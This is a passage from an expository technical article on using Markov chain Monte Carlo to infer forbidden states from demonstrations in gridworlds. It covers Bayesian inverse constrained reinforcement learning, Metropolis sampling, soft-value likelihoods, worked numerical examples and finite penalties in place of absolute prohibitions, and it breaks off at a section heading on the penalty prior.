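# Markov Chain Monte Carlo Sampling of Forbidden States in Gridworlds and Other Tabular Tasks

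## Inferring forbidden states from behaviour

Constraint inference means working out, from a record of an agent's behaviour, which states were off limits to it. The record consists of demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions from a person or program that knew the prohibitions and obeyed them while carrying out its task. One statistical approach gives each state a yes/no variable for "forbidden" and draws many complete assignments of these variables at random, with assignments that explain the demonstrations well turning up more often than poor ones. It draws them using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a technique from statistics and statistical physics. Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (BICRL), which dates from 2021, was the first method to apply MCMC to whole sets of prohibitions.

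Inferring forbidden states from behaviour is useful in practice because people find it hard to write down every prohibition. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, point out that specifying every constraint by hand is slow and error-prone, and that some constraints vary with the user. Constraints can also vary with place. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general-purpose model of driving that includes speeds up to 500 km/h. On a particular road, a speed limit may rule out everything above 100 km/h. The general model doesn't include that limit, but the behaviour of drivers on the road reflects it.

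### A gridworld and a detour

Much of this work uses gridworlds, boards of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Take a board of nine cells, with the start in cell 7 and the goal in cell 9:

```
1  2  3
4  5  6
7  8  9
```

A gridworld is a small example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the mathematical model behind most of reinforcement learning. The states are the cells, and the actions are the moves up, down, left and right. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. Moving right from cell 4 always leads to cell 5 if the floor is dry, but on a slippery floor it might lead there nine times in ten and to cell 1 or 7 otherwise. The agent also receives a numerical reward, such as −1 for every move until it reaches the goal. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward that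 arrives t moves from now is multiplied by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Once the transitions, reward and discount are fixed, a computer can work out the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. If the number of states is finite, it can do this by keeping a table of values and updating the entries until they settle. Such tasks are therefore called "tabular", and they need not involve a map. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) used adventure games in which a state records where the player is, whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked.

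On the nine-cell board with γ = 0.9, the best route from cell 7 to cell 9 goes through cell 8 and earns −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. Suppose the demonstrator instead goes 7, 4, 5, 6, 9, which takes four moves and earns −3.439. This suggests that cell 8 is forbidden, because the demonstrator would otherwise have given up 1.539 for no reason, whereas the four-move route is the best one available without cell 8. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) built a general procedure on this kind of reasoning in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. Their algorithm samples trajectories that would have done better than the demonstrated one and assumes that each must break some constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it.

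Cells 1, 2 and 3 are also unvisited, but this is much weaker evidence of a prohibition, because a demonstrator in a hurry had no reason to go there. An unvisited state is evidence of a prohibition only to the extent that one would have expected a visit. Scobee and Sastry found the same effect with a forbidden move in a 9-by-9 gridworld, using 100 simulated demonstrations from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Their algorithm did not report a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent making that trip would hardly ever have moved that way anyway.

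Demonstrations rarely identify a single set of forbidden states. If prohibitions are absolute and the demonstrator never errs, exactly eight assignments make 7, 4, 5, 6, 9 the best route. All eight forbid cell 8 and allow the five visited cells, and they differ only in which top-row cells they forbid. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar case in which three different forbidden regions all fit one demonstrated path, and call the problem ill-posed for this reason.

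### Why the task reward is assumed known

An observer can infer a forbidden state from the detour only if they know the demonstrator's rewards. If cell 5 holds a one-off bonus of 3, the four-move route earns −0.739 and the direct route −1.9, so the bonus alone can explain the detour, without a prohibition on cell 8. An observer who doesn't know whether there is a bonus or a prohibition cannot tell from this one path which of them explains it.

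Most methods therefore fix one of the two unknowns. Chou, Berenson and Ozay assume a known cost function so that they can reason about the constraint explicitly. Liu and colleagues say that methods usually make this assumption to make the problem identifiable, meaning that the data could in principle determine the answer. The known part is called the nominal reward, which is the reward for the task itself before any penalty for entering forbidden states. Some work infers reward and constraints together, but Liu and colleagues warn that this can substantially increase the ambiguity already present in each problem alone.

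According to Scobee and Sastry, a nominal reward can come from a generic description of the task, such as "minimise the time to the goal", or from behaviour recorded before the constraint existed. They tested the second source with sixteen volunteers, who walked across a floor to a fixed goal, and mapped the walks onto cells one foot square. They first estimated a nominal reward based on distance from walks over the empty floor, then inferred which cells had become forbidden from walks around an obstacle. The algorithm found the central obstacle, but it missed some of the obstacle's cells and marked three cells outside it.

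This is probably the cleanest way to get a nominal reward, but it requires observing behaviour from before the prohibitions applied, which many applications can't do. If the reward is guessed instead, any error in the guess can carry over into the inferred prohibitions. For example, a walker who avoids a corner because it is draughty will look like one who is forbidden to enter it.

### Indicators, and how many hypotheses there are

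The forbidden-state indicator c(s) equals 1 if state s is supposed to be forbidden and 0 if it is supposed to be allowed. A vector c with one entry for each of the n states is a constraint hypothesis. On the nine-cell board, the hypothesis that only cell 8 is forbidden is the vector 000000010. Papadimitriou and Brown credit the idea of these indicators to integer programming, a branch of optimisation that uses on/off variables to describe an awkwardly shaped forbidden region as a collection of simple ones. Their later method attaches the indicators to features of a state rather than to individual states.

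Each state is either forbidden or allowed, so n states give 2ⁿ hypotheses. The 3-by-3 board has 512, and a computer can check them all. A 5-by-5 board has about 34 million, which is still feasible if each check is quick. A 10-by-10 board has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years at a million checks a second. That rate is optimistic, because each check involves working out how an agent would behave under that hypothesis.

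If the demonstrators visited 40 of the 100 cells and never broke a rule, we can rule out those 40, but the other 60 still leave about 10¹⁸ hypotheses about which cells are forbidden. If demonstrators sometimes make mistakes, a visit does not prove that a cell is allowed. Scobee and Sastry noted that the number of hypotheses grows exponentially, and avoided searching them all by adding one constraint at a time, always the one that helped most.

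Sampling avoids it in a different way. If we could draw hypotheses at random, each with its probability given the demonstrations, the share of draws with c(8) = 1 would estimate the probability that cell 8 is forbidden. The precision of that estimate depends on the number of independent draws, not on the number of hypotheses. A thousand independent draws give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, whether the board has nine cells or nine hundred. However, successive draws from a Markov chain are correlated, so a real run needs more draws to reach the same precision, sometimes many more.

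### Bayes' rule and the Metropolis rule

The probability that a hypothesis deserves comes from Bayes' rule. With D for the demonstrations,

P(c | D) = P(D | c) × P(c) / P(D).

P(c) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before observing the behaviour. P(D | c) is the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations if the hypothesis were true. Computing it requires a model of a demonstrator who usually, though not always, prefers the better action. The product of the prior and the likelihood, divided by P(D), is the posterior P(c | D), the probability of the hypothesis given the demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry use a uniform prior, which treats all constraint sets as equally probable, so the posterior is proportional to the likelihood. BICRL also infers a penalty p, which it subtracts from the reward for each entry into a forbidden state, so its posterior covers pairs of a hypothesis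 and a penalty, and Bayes' rule keeps the same form.

The numerator can be calculated for any one hypothesis, but the denominator is harder. P(D) is the normalising constant that makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it means summing P(D | c) × P(c) over every hypothesis, which requires the same enumeration as before, with 1.3 × 10³⁰ hypotheses on the larger board.

A Markov chain gets round this. In general, a Markov chain is a random process in which the next position depends only on the present one. The chain in question does not move over the board. Each of its positions is an entire hypothesis, so that one step might lead from "only cell 8 is forbidden" to "cells 2 and 8 are forbidden". (The demonstrator's walk from cell to cell is a separate process, and the shared word "Markov" is apt to confuse.)

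The Metropolis rule governs the steps. From the current hypothesis c, the sampler makes a proposal c′, for instance by picking one indicator at random and flipping it. It then compares the two posterior probabilities and accepts the proposal with probability

min(1, P(c′ | D) / P(c | D)).

The sampler always accepts a proposal that is at least as probable as the current hypothesis. It accepts a less probable proposal with probability equal to the proposal's probability divided by the current hypothesis's. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays at the current hypothesis and counts it as a sample again.

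Only a ratio enters the rule, and P(D) is the same number in both of its halves:

P(c′ | D) / P(c | D) = [P(D | c′) × P(c′)] / [P(D | c) × P(c)].

The normalising constant therefore cancels. Ramachandran and Amir likewise note that this constant is hard to calculate, but that their own sampler needs only the ratio of the densities at two points.

An example with only two hypotheses shows why the rule produces the right frequencies. Suppose A has a numerator of 0.006 and B has 0.002, so their posterior probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. A proposal to move from B to A always succeeds, while a proposal to move from A to B succeeds one time in three. Now suppose there are many such chains, three quarters of them at A and a quarter at B. At the next step, a third of the chains at A move to B, and all the chains at B move to A. Each group is a quarter of the total, so the proportions stay the same.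 From any other starting mixture, the proportions move towards these. If the rule accepted only improvements, every chain would end at A, and the samples would give no information about how probable B is.

The same argument applies to each pair when there are more hypotheses, provided that proposals are symmetric (c′ is as likely to be proposed from c as c is from c′) and that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of steps. Flipping a randomly chosen indicator meets both conditions as long as no hypothesis along the way has probability zero. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and it does not limit how many steps that takes.

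### From sampled rewards to sampled prohibitions

Ramachandran and Amir inferred a different unknown, the expert's reward function. Inferring rewards from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought to Markov decision processes in 2000. Ramachandran and Amir argued that a typical problem contains too little information to identify a single reward function, which was what the field was then looking for. In their four-state example, a reward in any of three states explains the expert's behaviour equally well. They put a prior on reward functions, allowed for a fallible expert, and sampled from the posterior with PolicyWalk, a Metropolis-type chain that steps between neighbouring points on a fine lattice of reward values. On a 16-state problem, the samples looked much like the true distribution of rewards given the same behaviour. PolicyWalk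 was still in use as a baseline in 2024, when *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* timed a new sampler against it on gridworlds from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12.

Scobee and Sastry kept the reward fixed and inferred the constraints, but they returned to a single answer, the constraint set that makes the demonstrations most probable. Their formulation also requires every demonstration to respect every constraint to be found, so if even one trajectory passes through a forbidden cell, the algorithm can't identify that cell as forbidden. They suggested relaxing this requirement in future work.

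BICRL combined the two lines of work. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar proposed inferring a probability distribution over constraints in a 2021 workshop paper, *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In the journal version, *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) claim several advantages over earlier algorithms. They say BICRL can learn from fragments of trajectories, even isolated state-action pairs, and tolerates imperfect demonstrators and random transitions. They add that a distribution, unlike a single estimate, shows where evidence is limited, which helps in deciding which demonstration to request next and how cautiously to act in the meantime. They also report more accurate constraints and safer policies than with earlier methods.

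This approach requires a finite list of states to attach indicators to. Liu and colleagues observe that BICRL has been tested mainly in discrete state spaces, and that sampling a constraint set from a continuous space is computationally intractable. Work on continuous spaces has mostly dropped the indicators. For example, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) also keeps a posterior over an unknown constraint, but represents the constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, instead of a vector of zeros and ones.

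## How one hypothesis is scored

The Metropolis rule requires the likelihood P(D | c, p) of both the current hypothesis and the proposed one. To compute a likelihood, the sampler subtracts the penalties from the nominal reward, calculates the value of each action under the new reward, converts these values into action probabilities, and multiplies together the probabilities of the recorded actions.

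### From prohibitions to action probabilities

Papadimitriou and Brown write the full reward as the nominal reward plus a penalty term that a binary indicator switches on or off. With one indicator per state and p as a positive number, the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′ is

r(s, a) − p × c(s′).

If cell 8 is the only forbidden cell and p = 5, the reward for moving into cell 8 on the nine-cell board is −6 instead of −1, and the rewards for all other moves are unchanged. For now, we take p as given.

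The result is an ordinary MDP with a slightly different reward, and the next step is to solve it. The usual tool is the Bellman recursion, which defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. Write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and V(s) for the value of being in s. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [γV(s′) − p × c(s′)],

where T is the transition function and the sum runs over the possible next states. For a perfect planner, V(s) is simply the largest Q(s, a) available. But a perfect planner never makes a poor move, so one clumsy step in the record would rule out every hypothesis under which that step was a mistake. The soft Bellman recursion replaces the maximum with a smoother function:

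V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the actions. The probability of each action is then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These probabilities add up to 1, because exp(V(s)) is the sum of all the exp(Q(s, a)). If one action is far better than the rest, V(s) is close to that action's value and the policy nearly always chooses it. If two actions tie at value v and the others have much lower values, V(s) is about v + log 2 (roughly v + 0.69), and each of the two has probability of about one half. A computer starts from any guess at the values, applies the two equations to every state, and repeats until the values barely change. If the task lasts a fixed number of moves, it can work backwards from the last move instead.

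*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) uses this recursion, without discounting, to infer absolute prohibitions. The recursion comes from Ziebart's principle of maximum causal entropy, which assumes that the demonstrator is trying to earn reward and otherwise leaves the action probabilities as spread out as possible. "Causal" means that each choice may depend on the states reached so far but not on slips that haven't happened yet. This restriction matters only when the floor is slippery. McPherson and colleagues note that Scobee and Sastry's earlier model, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, works only for deterministic systems.

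These equations set the softmax temperature to 1. For any other temperature, we first divide all rewards and penalties by it. At temperature 1, an action whose value is one unit higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, so the temperature effectively sets the units for rewards and penalties. A demonstrator with a low temperature almost always takes the best action. If the temperature is high, the demonstrator acts almost at random, and the record provides little evidence about prohibitions.

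### Soft values or optimal values

An older way to allow for mistakes is to compute the ordinary optimal values, with the maximum left in, and apply the softmax only when turning values into action probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir did this for rewards. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes their action probabilities as a Boltzmann distribution over action values with an inverse temperature, which is the same softmax. Using optimal values assumes that the demonstrator may err now but plans as if they will never err again, whereas using soft values assumes that they plan as if they will keep choosing in the same noisy way.

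The same demonstration can imply different things under the two models. Suppose a left turn leads to the goal at a total cost of 4, and a right turn leads to a junction with two onward routes, each also with a total cost of 4. With optimal values, the turns are equally good, so each has probability 1/2. With soft values, the extra route raises the value of turning right by log 2, so its probability is 2/3. Now suppose one of the two right-hand routes is forbidden, with p = 5. The optimal value of turning right stays the same because the other route is still open, so the probability of turning left is still 1/2. With soft values, the probability of turning left rises from 0.33 to 0.50. A single left turn is therefore mild evidence of a prohibition beyond the junction under the soft model, and no evidence under the optimal-value model.

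Liu and colleagues say that BICRL uses soft values, and they present its likelihood as an application of maximum causal entropy. This account may not be accurate, because their equation for Q multiplies the penalty by the logarithm of a 0/1 indicator, which can only be zero or minus infinity. The size of the penalty would then never matter, yet in the same passage they describe BICRL as estimating a "penalty reward". The equations therefore can't be an exact transcription of the method. BICRL could plausibly use optimal values instead, since it descends from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. The soft recursion above keeps Liu and colleagues' soft values but uses a finite penalty. The choice between soft and optimal values doesn't affect the three-route example below, because the demonstrator makes only one decision.

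### Why fragments of a trajectory are enough

The probability of a complete trajectory is the probability of its starting state, times the probability of each transition, times the probability of each action. Prohibitions change what a demonstrator chooses, but they don't change where the demonstrator starts or how slippery the floor is. Liu and colleagues accordingly collect the first two parts into a constant, which cancels in the Metropolis ratio. What remains is

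P(D | c, p) ∝ π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …,

with one factor for every recorded pair of a state and an action. In practice, a program adds logarithms instead of multiplying. A hundred actions with probability one half each give a product of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a longer record would soon be too small for the computer to represent.

This product lets BICRL learn from partial trajectories and disjoint state-action pairs, which Papadimitriou and colleagues list among the method's advantages. Each factor is the probability of an action given the state in which the demonstrator took it, regardless of how the demonstrator got there. If a camera misses ten moves, the product has ten fewer factors, and the remaining ones are still correct. This assumes that the gaps are unrelated to the demonstrator's choices. If the camera recorded only left turns, for example, they would seem more common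 than they were.

A likelihood built on whole trajectories is less accommodating. Scobee and Sastry give each allowed trajectory a probability of exp(R)/Z, where R is its total reward and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all allowed trajectories. A fragment has no total reward, so to score it one would have to add up all the ways it might have begun and ended. For complete trajectories with certain transitions and no discounting, the two likelihoods agree. In that case Q(s, a) is the reward for the move (less any penalty) plus the value of the next state, so the logarithm of each factor is

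reward + V(next state) − V(present state).

When we add up the log-probabilities of the steps in a trajectory, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. We take the value of the goal as zero, so the sum is R − V(s₀). The likelihood is therefore exp(R)/exp(V(s₀)), where exp(V(s₀)) is Z. For a fragment, the value of the last state doesn't cancel, and it accounts for the rest of the trajectory.

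An isolated state-action pair must contain everything the choice depended on. In Liu and colleagues' equations, the values carry a time index because, with a fixed number of moves, the best action can depend on how many are left. Scoring an isolated pair with those values therefore requires knowing when it occurred. With discounting and no deadline, the time is irrelevant because the policy is the same at every moment. Missing history is a more serious problem. If a rule forbids cell 8 only to someone who hasn't yet picked up a key, then "in cell 7, moved up" is ambiguous unless the state records the key. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) met the same problem in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, where rewards depend on more than the current state, and had to add history to the demonstrations.

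### Three routes and eight hypotheses

We can compute everything exactly in a small invented example. A demonstrator can reach the goal by three routes, which pass through cells A, B and D and have total rewards of −2, −4 and −6, respectively. Each of these three cells may be forbidden, and all other cells are known to be allowed. We set p = 5 and the temperature to 1, with no discounting, and give each of the eight hypotheses the same prior probability. The record contains one trip, through B.

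Under the hypothesis that only A is forbidden, the three routes have costs of 7, 4 and 6, including the penalty, so their weights are exp(−7) = 0.00091, exp(−4) = 0.01832 and exp(−6) = 0.00248. The probability of going through B is 0.01832 / 0.02171 = 0.844. The same calculation for every hypothesis gives the table below, where the digits stand for A, B and D in that order. Since the prior is uniform, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is its likelihood divided by the sum of all eight, 2.186.

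| Hypothesis | Cost via A, B, D | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.117 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 7, 4, 6 | 0.844 | 0.386 |
| 001 | 2, 4, 11 | 0.119 | 0.055 |
| 101 | 7, 4, 11 | 0.952 | 0.435 |
| 010 | 2, 9, 6 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 110 | 7, 9, 6 | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| 011 | 2, 9, 11 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 111 | 7, 9, 11 | 0.117 | 0.054 |

The marginal probability that a cell is forbidden is the sum of the posteriors of the hypotheses that forbid it. Hypotheses 100, 101, 110 and 111 forbid A, and their posteriors add up to 0.89. The sum is 0.07 for B and 0.54 for D. All three probabilities started at 0.5, so one detour has made it quite probable that A is forbidden and very unlikely that B is, but has hardly changed the probability for D.

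These figures depend on the temperature. At temperature 1, the best hypothesis, 101, makes the trip 8.1 times as probable as the hypothesis with no prohibitions does. At temperature 10, the ratio is only 1.4, because a demonstrator that erratic would often take the route through B even if nothing were prohibited.

If the record contains three identical trips, we cube each likelihood before normalising. The marginals become 0.998 for A, 0.001 for B and 0.59 for D. Cubing treats the trips as three separate decisions, which is doubtful for a commuter who takes the same road every day out of habit. Liu and colleagues describe BICRL as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next, which can overcount evidence in a similar way. This is sound if each run uses new demonstrations, but three runs on one trip would also give A a marginal of 0.998, with only a third of the evidence.

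### Why D stays near its prior

The demonstrator avoided both A and D, but the marginal probability that A is forbidden rises to 0.89, while the one for D barely changes. With no prohibitions, a demonstrator would go through A 87% of the time and through D only 1.6% of the time. Forbidding A therefore removes the main alternative to B and multiplies the likelihood of the trip by 7.2, whereas forbidding D multiplies it by only 1.016.

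The evidence about D also depends on whether A is forbidden. If it is, D is the only reasonable alternative to B, and a demonstrator who could use D would choose it 11% of the time. Forbidding D too multiplies the likelihood of each trip through B by 1.13. Each trip is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates, and D's marginal probability of being forbidden reaches 0.95 after 25 trips through B and none through D.

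D's marginal stays close to its prior when the prior changes. Suppose each cell has a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, independently of the others. After one trip, the marginals are 0.45 for A, 0.003 for B and 0.11 for D. After three trips, they are 0.98 for A and 0.14 for D. D's marginal of 0.54 under the uniform prior therefore mostly reflects the prior probability of 0.5, and shouldn't be read as a finding that D is probably forbidden.

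The prior matters even more because the likelihood alone favours long lists of prohibitions. In the table, the highest likelihood is for 101, which forbids both unused cells, although the trip contains almost no information about D. McPherson and colleagues state more generally, for absolute prohibitions and limits on risk, that tightening a constraint never lowers the likelihood as long as every demonstration still satisfies it. This affected their own experiment, in which they simulated 100 demonstrations in a gridworld where moves slipped in a random direction one time in ten. They added constraints one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry had done. The first three raised the likelihood drastically, and the gains fell off after the fourth. The fifth was still a true constraint, but the sixth was a false one on the edge of the area that the demonstrations covered.

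### Why forbidding everything scores the same as forbidding nothing

The hypotheses 000 and 111 have the same likelihood. Forbidding all three cells adds 5 to the cost of every route, which multiplies every weight by exp(−5). This factor cancels when we divide by the total, so the probability of each route is unchanged. More trips therefore can't separate the two hypotheses in this example, and only lower the likelihood of both relative to 100 and 101.

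This also explains most of B's remaining 0.07, since 0.054 of it comes from hypothesis 111. Under that hypothesis, every route broke a rule, and the demonstrator's route wasn't even the best one available. If prohibitions were absolute, the visit to B would have immediately shown that B wasn't forbidden.

Because of the same cancellation, demonstrations may not show whether a heavily used cell is forbidden. Suppose all three routes first pass through a doorway, and we add an indicator for it. Forbidding the doorway adds the same penalty of 5 to every route, so its marginal stays at exactly 0.5 even if a thousand demonstrators walk through it. To learn anything about the doorway, the observer needs demonstrators who could have avoided it. For example, suppose the original demonstrator can also stay at home, at a cost of 8 and with no penalty. The likelihood of the trip through B is still 0.117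 if nothing is forbidden, but it falls to 0.089 if all three cells are, because the penalties make staying at home more likely.

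## Finite penalties in place of absolute prohibitions

The penalty of 5 in the three-route example discourages the demonstrator from entering a forbidden cell but, unlike an absolute prohibition, doesn't rule it out. If A alone is forbidden, the demonstrator still goes through it on 4% of trips. Replacing a prohibition with a finite penalty is an idea from constrained optimisation.

### From a limit to a price

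A constrained MDP asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep some expected cost within a limit. Here the cost is the number of entries into forbidden states, and we call the limit ε. The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

E[total reward] − λ × (E[entries] − ε).

The Lagrange multiplier λ is non-negative. For a fixed λ, the term λε is constant and doesn't affect which policy is best, so the planner maximises a reward that drops by λ each time it enters a forbidden state. Solving the constrained problem means finding the penalty λ at which the planner stays within the limit.

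On the nine-cell board with cell 8 forbidden, the direct route through cell 8 earns 1.539 more reward than the detour before any penalty. A perfect planner therefore always takes the direct route if the penalty for entering cell 8 is below 1.539, and never does if it is above. Any penalty above 1.539 enforces a limit of zero entries, but a limit of one entry in ten trips requires a penalty of exactly 1.539, where the two routes are equally good and the planner can take the direct one on a tenth of its trips.

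Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard if the limit equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, usually zero, and soft if the limit is higher. Papadimitriou and Brown use "soft" in another sense. They start from a Lagrangian with a limit of zero, observe that its multiplier can be viewed as the average penalty for violating constraints, and then assume that the agent incurs this penalty at each violation, with no limit on violations. (Their Lagrangian discounts rewards but not violations, whereas a penalty inside the reward is discounted too.) *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) also attaches a finite penalty to each constraint. Its motivating example is a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. For a rule with exceptions like that, a finite penalty may be a more accurate description than an absolute prohibition.

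Papadimitriou and Brown write the resulting reward as

r(s) = (wₙ + c ∘ wₚ)ᵀ φ(s).

Here φ(s) is a list of features of the state, wₙ the known nominal weights, wₚ the unknown penalty weights, and c the indicators. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so a penalty counts only if its indicator is 1. In one test, a point moves across a plane towards a target. The four features are the inverse distance to the target, whether the point is in an orange region, whether it is in a red region, and whether it has yet to reach the target. The nominal weights are 1, 0, 0 and −1. The true weights are 1, −10, −100 and −1, so the second and third features are constraints, and the red region's penalty is ten times the orange region's.

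If we give every state its own feature and every feature the same penalty weight −p, the reward becomes the nominal reward minus p × c(s). BICRL uses this single penalty. Papadimitriou and Brown consider using a single penalty a weakness of earlier methods, because hitting a pedestrian is much worse than hitting a tree branch.

Liu and colleagues' equation for BICRL takes the logarithm of a 0/1 indicator, so the penalty for a forbidden state is infinite for any positive λ. The same expression can give finite penalties in the continuous methods they survey, where a neural network outputs a feasibility between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, a feasibility of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The penalty is infinite only when the feasibility is exactly 0.

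### Do absolute prohibitions trap the chain?

One possible argument for finite penalties is that the chain can't mix without them. If prohibitions are absolute, any hypothesis that forbids a state the demonstrators entered has zero likelihood. Suppose the demonstrators entered 20 cells and the chain starts from random indicators, as Papadimitriou and Brown's algorithm does. The starting hypothesis then has zero likelihood unless it allows all 20 cells, which happens with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If it forbids two or more of them, flipping any one indicator gives another hypothesis with zero likelihood, so the acceptance ratio is 0/0.

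When the current and proposed states both have a log-likelihood of minus infinity, the result depends on the code. A program that subtracts one log-likelihood from the other gets an undefined number and will typically reject every proposal. A program that accepts whenever the new log-likelihood is at least as large as the old one will accept every proposal, because minus infinity counts as equal to itself. The chain then moves without guidance from the likelihood and takes more than five million proposals on average to clear all 20 cells.

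However, this problem comes from the starting point, not from absolute prohibitions. Suppose the demonstrators break no prohibitions and choose among the allowed actions by softmax. Removing a prohibition from a hypothesis can make the demonstrations less probable, for instance by opening a shortcut that the demonstrators didn't take, but it can't make them impossible, because softmax gives every allowed action some probability. We can therefore start from any hypothesis with a positive likelihood and remove its prohibitions one at a time, and the likelihood will stay positive until none are left. Reversing these steps leads from the empty set to any other hypothesis with a positive likelihood, so single flips connect all such hypotheses.

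A chain that starts at the empty set can thus reach every possible hypothesis, and it never enters an impossible one because it accepts such proposals with probability zero. On the 100-cell board, it would waste a fifth of its proposals on the 20 demonstrated cells, but a program could avoid this by fixing those indicators at 0. According to *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Scobee and Sastry's one-at-a-time search also starts from the empty set.

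The argument needs a small change if the demonstrator is perfect. Removing the ban on cell 8 then does make the detour impossible, because a perfect demonstrator would have taken the direct route. But if the floor is dry, forbidding another unvisited cell never makes the demonstrated route worse than its alternatives. The possible hypotheses are therefore connected through the one that forbids every unvisited cell, and the chain should start there.

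In the three-route example, little else changes. If prohibitions are absolute, one trip through B gives the four hypotheses that forbid B a likelihood of zero. The marginals are then 0.89 for A, 0 for B and 0.53 for D, compared with 0.89, 0.07 and 0.54 when p = 5. Among the four remaining hypotheses, even the least likely flip is accepted 12% of the time when proposed, so this chain mixes easily.

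### Mistakes and slippery floors

Finite penalties are needed when the record contains violations. Suppose there are ten trips, nine through B and one through A. If prohibitions are absolute, every hypothesis that forbids A has a likelihood of zero, so A's marginal is exactly 0 despite the nine detours through B. With p = 5 and a uniform prior, A's marginal is above 0.999999, because a demonstrator who is free to use A would very rarely choose B on nine of ten trips.

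A user could instead delete the trip through A before running the sampler, but this requires knowing which trips broke a rule, and the rules are what the sampler is supposed to find. The user could also keep the prohibitions absolute and assume that the demonstrator ignores them on a small fraction of moves. That fraction would be one more unknown, with much the same role as p.

Infinite penalties cause problems when transitions are random, even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake. On the slippery board, moving right from cell 4 leads to cell 1 5% of the time. If the penalty for entering cell 1 is infinite, so is the expected penalty for this move. The model then gives the move a probability of zero whenever a risk-free move is available, so a record that contains it rules out the hypothesis that cell 1 is forbidden. If every available move carries some risk, they all have a value of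 minus infinity and the softmax is undefined. With a finite penalty p, the expected penalty for the move is only 0.05 × p.

McPherson and colleagues keep their prohibitions absolute by setting a limit on risk. As Liu and colleagues present the rule, an action is allowed if its chance of leading to each forbidden state is at most a threshold set for that state. This allows for slips, but someone has to choose or estimate the thresholds, and every risk below the threshold counts as harmless. With a threshold of 5%, a demonstrator has no reason to prefer a risk-free move to one with a 4.9% risk.

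A demonstrator facing a finite penalty weighs the risk of incurring it against the extra moves needed to avoid it. In the gridworld that Glazier and colleagues used, the demonstrator loses 4 points for a horizontal or vertical move, gains 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 50 for violating a constraint. One action in ten fails and is replaced by a random one. If all eight directions are equally likely after a failure, a demonstrator moving beside a forbidden cell has a 1.25% chance per move of slipping into it, an expected loss of 0.625 points. A detour that adds one straight move loses 4 points. A sensible demonstrator will therefore walk beside the forbidden cell for several moves rather than take the detour, and will occasionally slip in.

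### What the size of the penalty does

For the hypothesis that only A is forbidden, the probability of a trip through B is

1 / (1 + e⁻² + e²⁻ᵖ).

The three terms in the denominator are the weights of B, D and A relative to B's. Only the last depends on p.

| Penalty p | Probability of going through B | Probability of going through A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.117 | 0.867 |
| 2 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| 5 | 0.844 | 0.042 |
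| 10 | 0.8805 | 0.0003 |
| No limit | 0.8808 | 0 |

Without the penalty, going through B costs 2 more than going through A, so the two routes tie at p = 2. Most of the change in the probability of B happens within a few units of this point. Between p = 5 and p = 10, it rises by less than four percentage points, and beyond 10 it hardly changes.

A prohibition is hard to detect if its penalty is smaller than the reward lost by taking the detour. A perfect planner would ignore a ban on cell 8 with a penalty of 1, because obeying it would reduce its reward by 1.539. Its demonstrations would be the same as if cell 8 were allowed, so no amount of data could reveal the ban. Demonstrations from a softmax demonstrator provide slightly more evidence. In the three-route example, a ban on A with p = 1 reduces its use from 87% of trips to 71%. An observer who knew p would need about 34 trips, on average,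 before the evidence favoured this ban over no prohibitions by 20 to 1, compared with two trips if p = 5.

A low penalty also affects how many cells the sampler marks as forbidden. The agent incurs the penalty each time it enters a forbidden cell, so penalties add up along a route. Suppose the route through A passes through two other cells that no other route uses. Forbidding all three with a penalty of 5/3 makes the route exactly as unattractive as forbidding one with a penalty of 5, so the observed trips are equally likely in both cases. If a user fixes p too low, the sampler can account for strong avoidance by marking several cells in a row as forbidden when only one is. This is a good reason to infer p together with the indicators, as BICRL does, though inferring it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

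### A prior for the penalty

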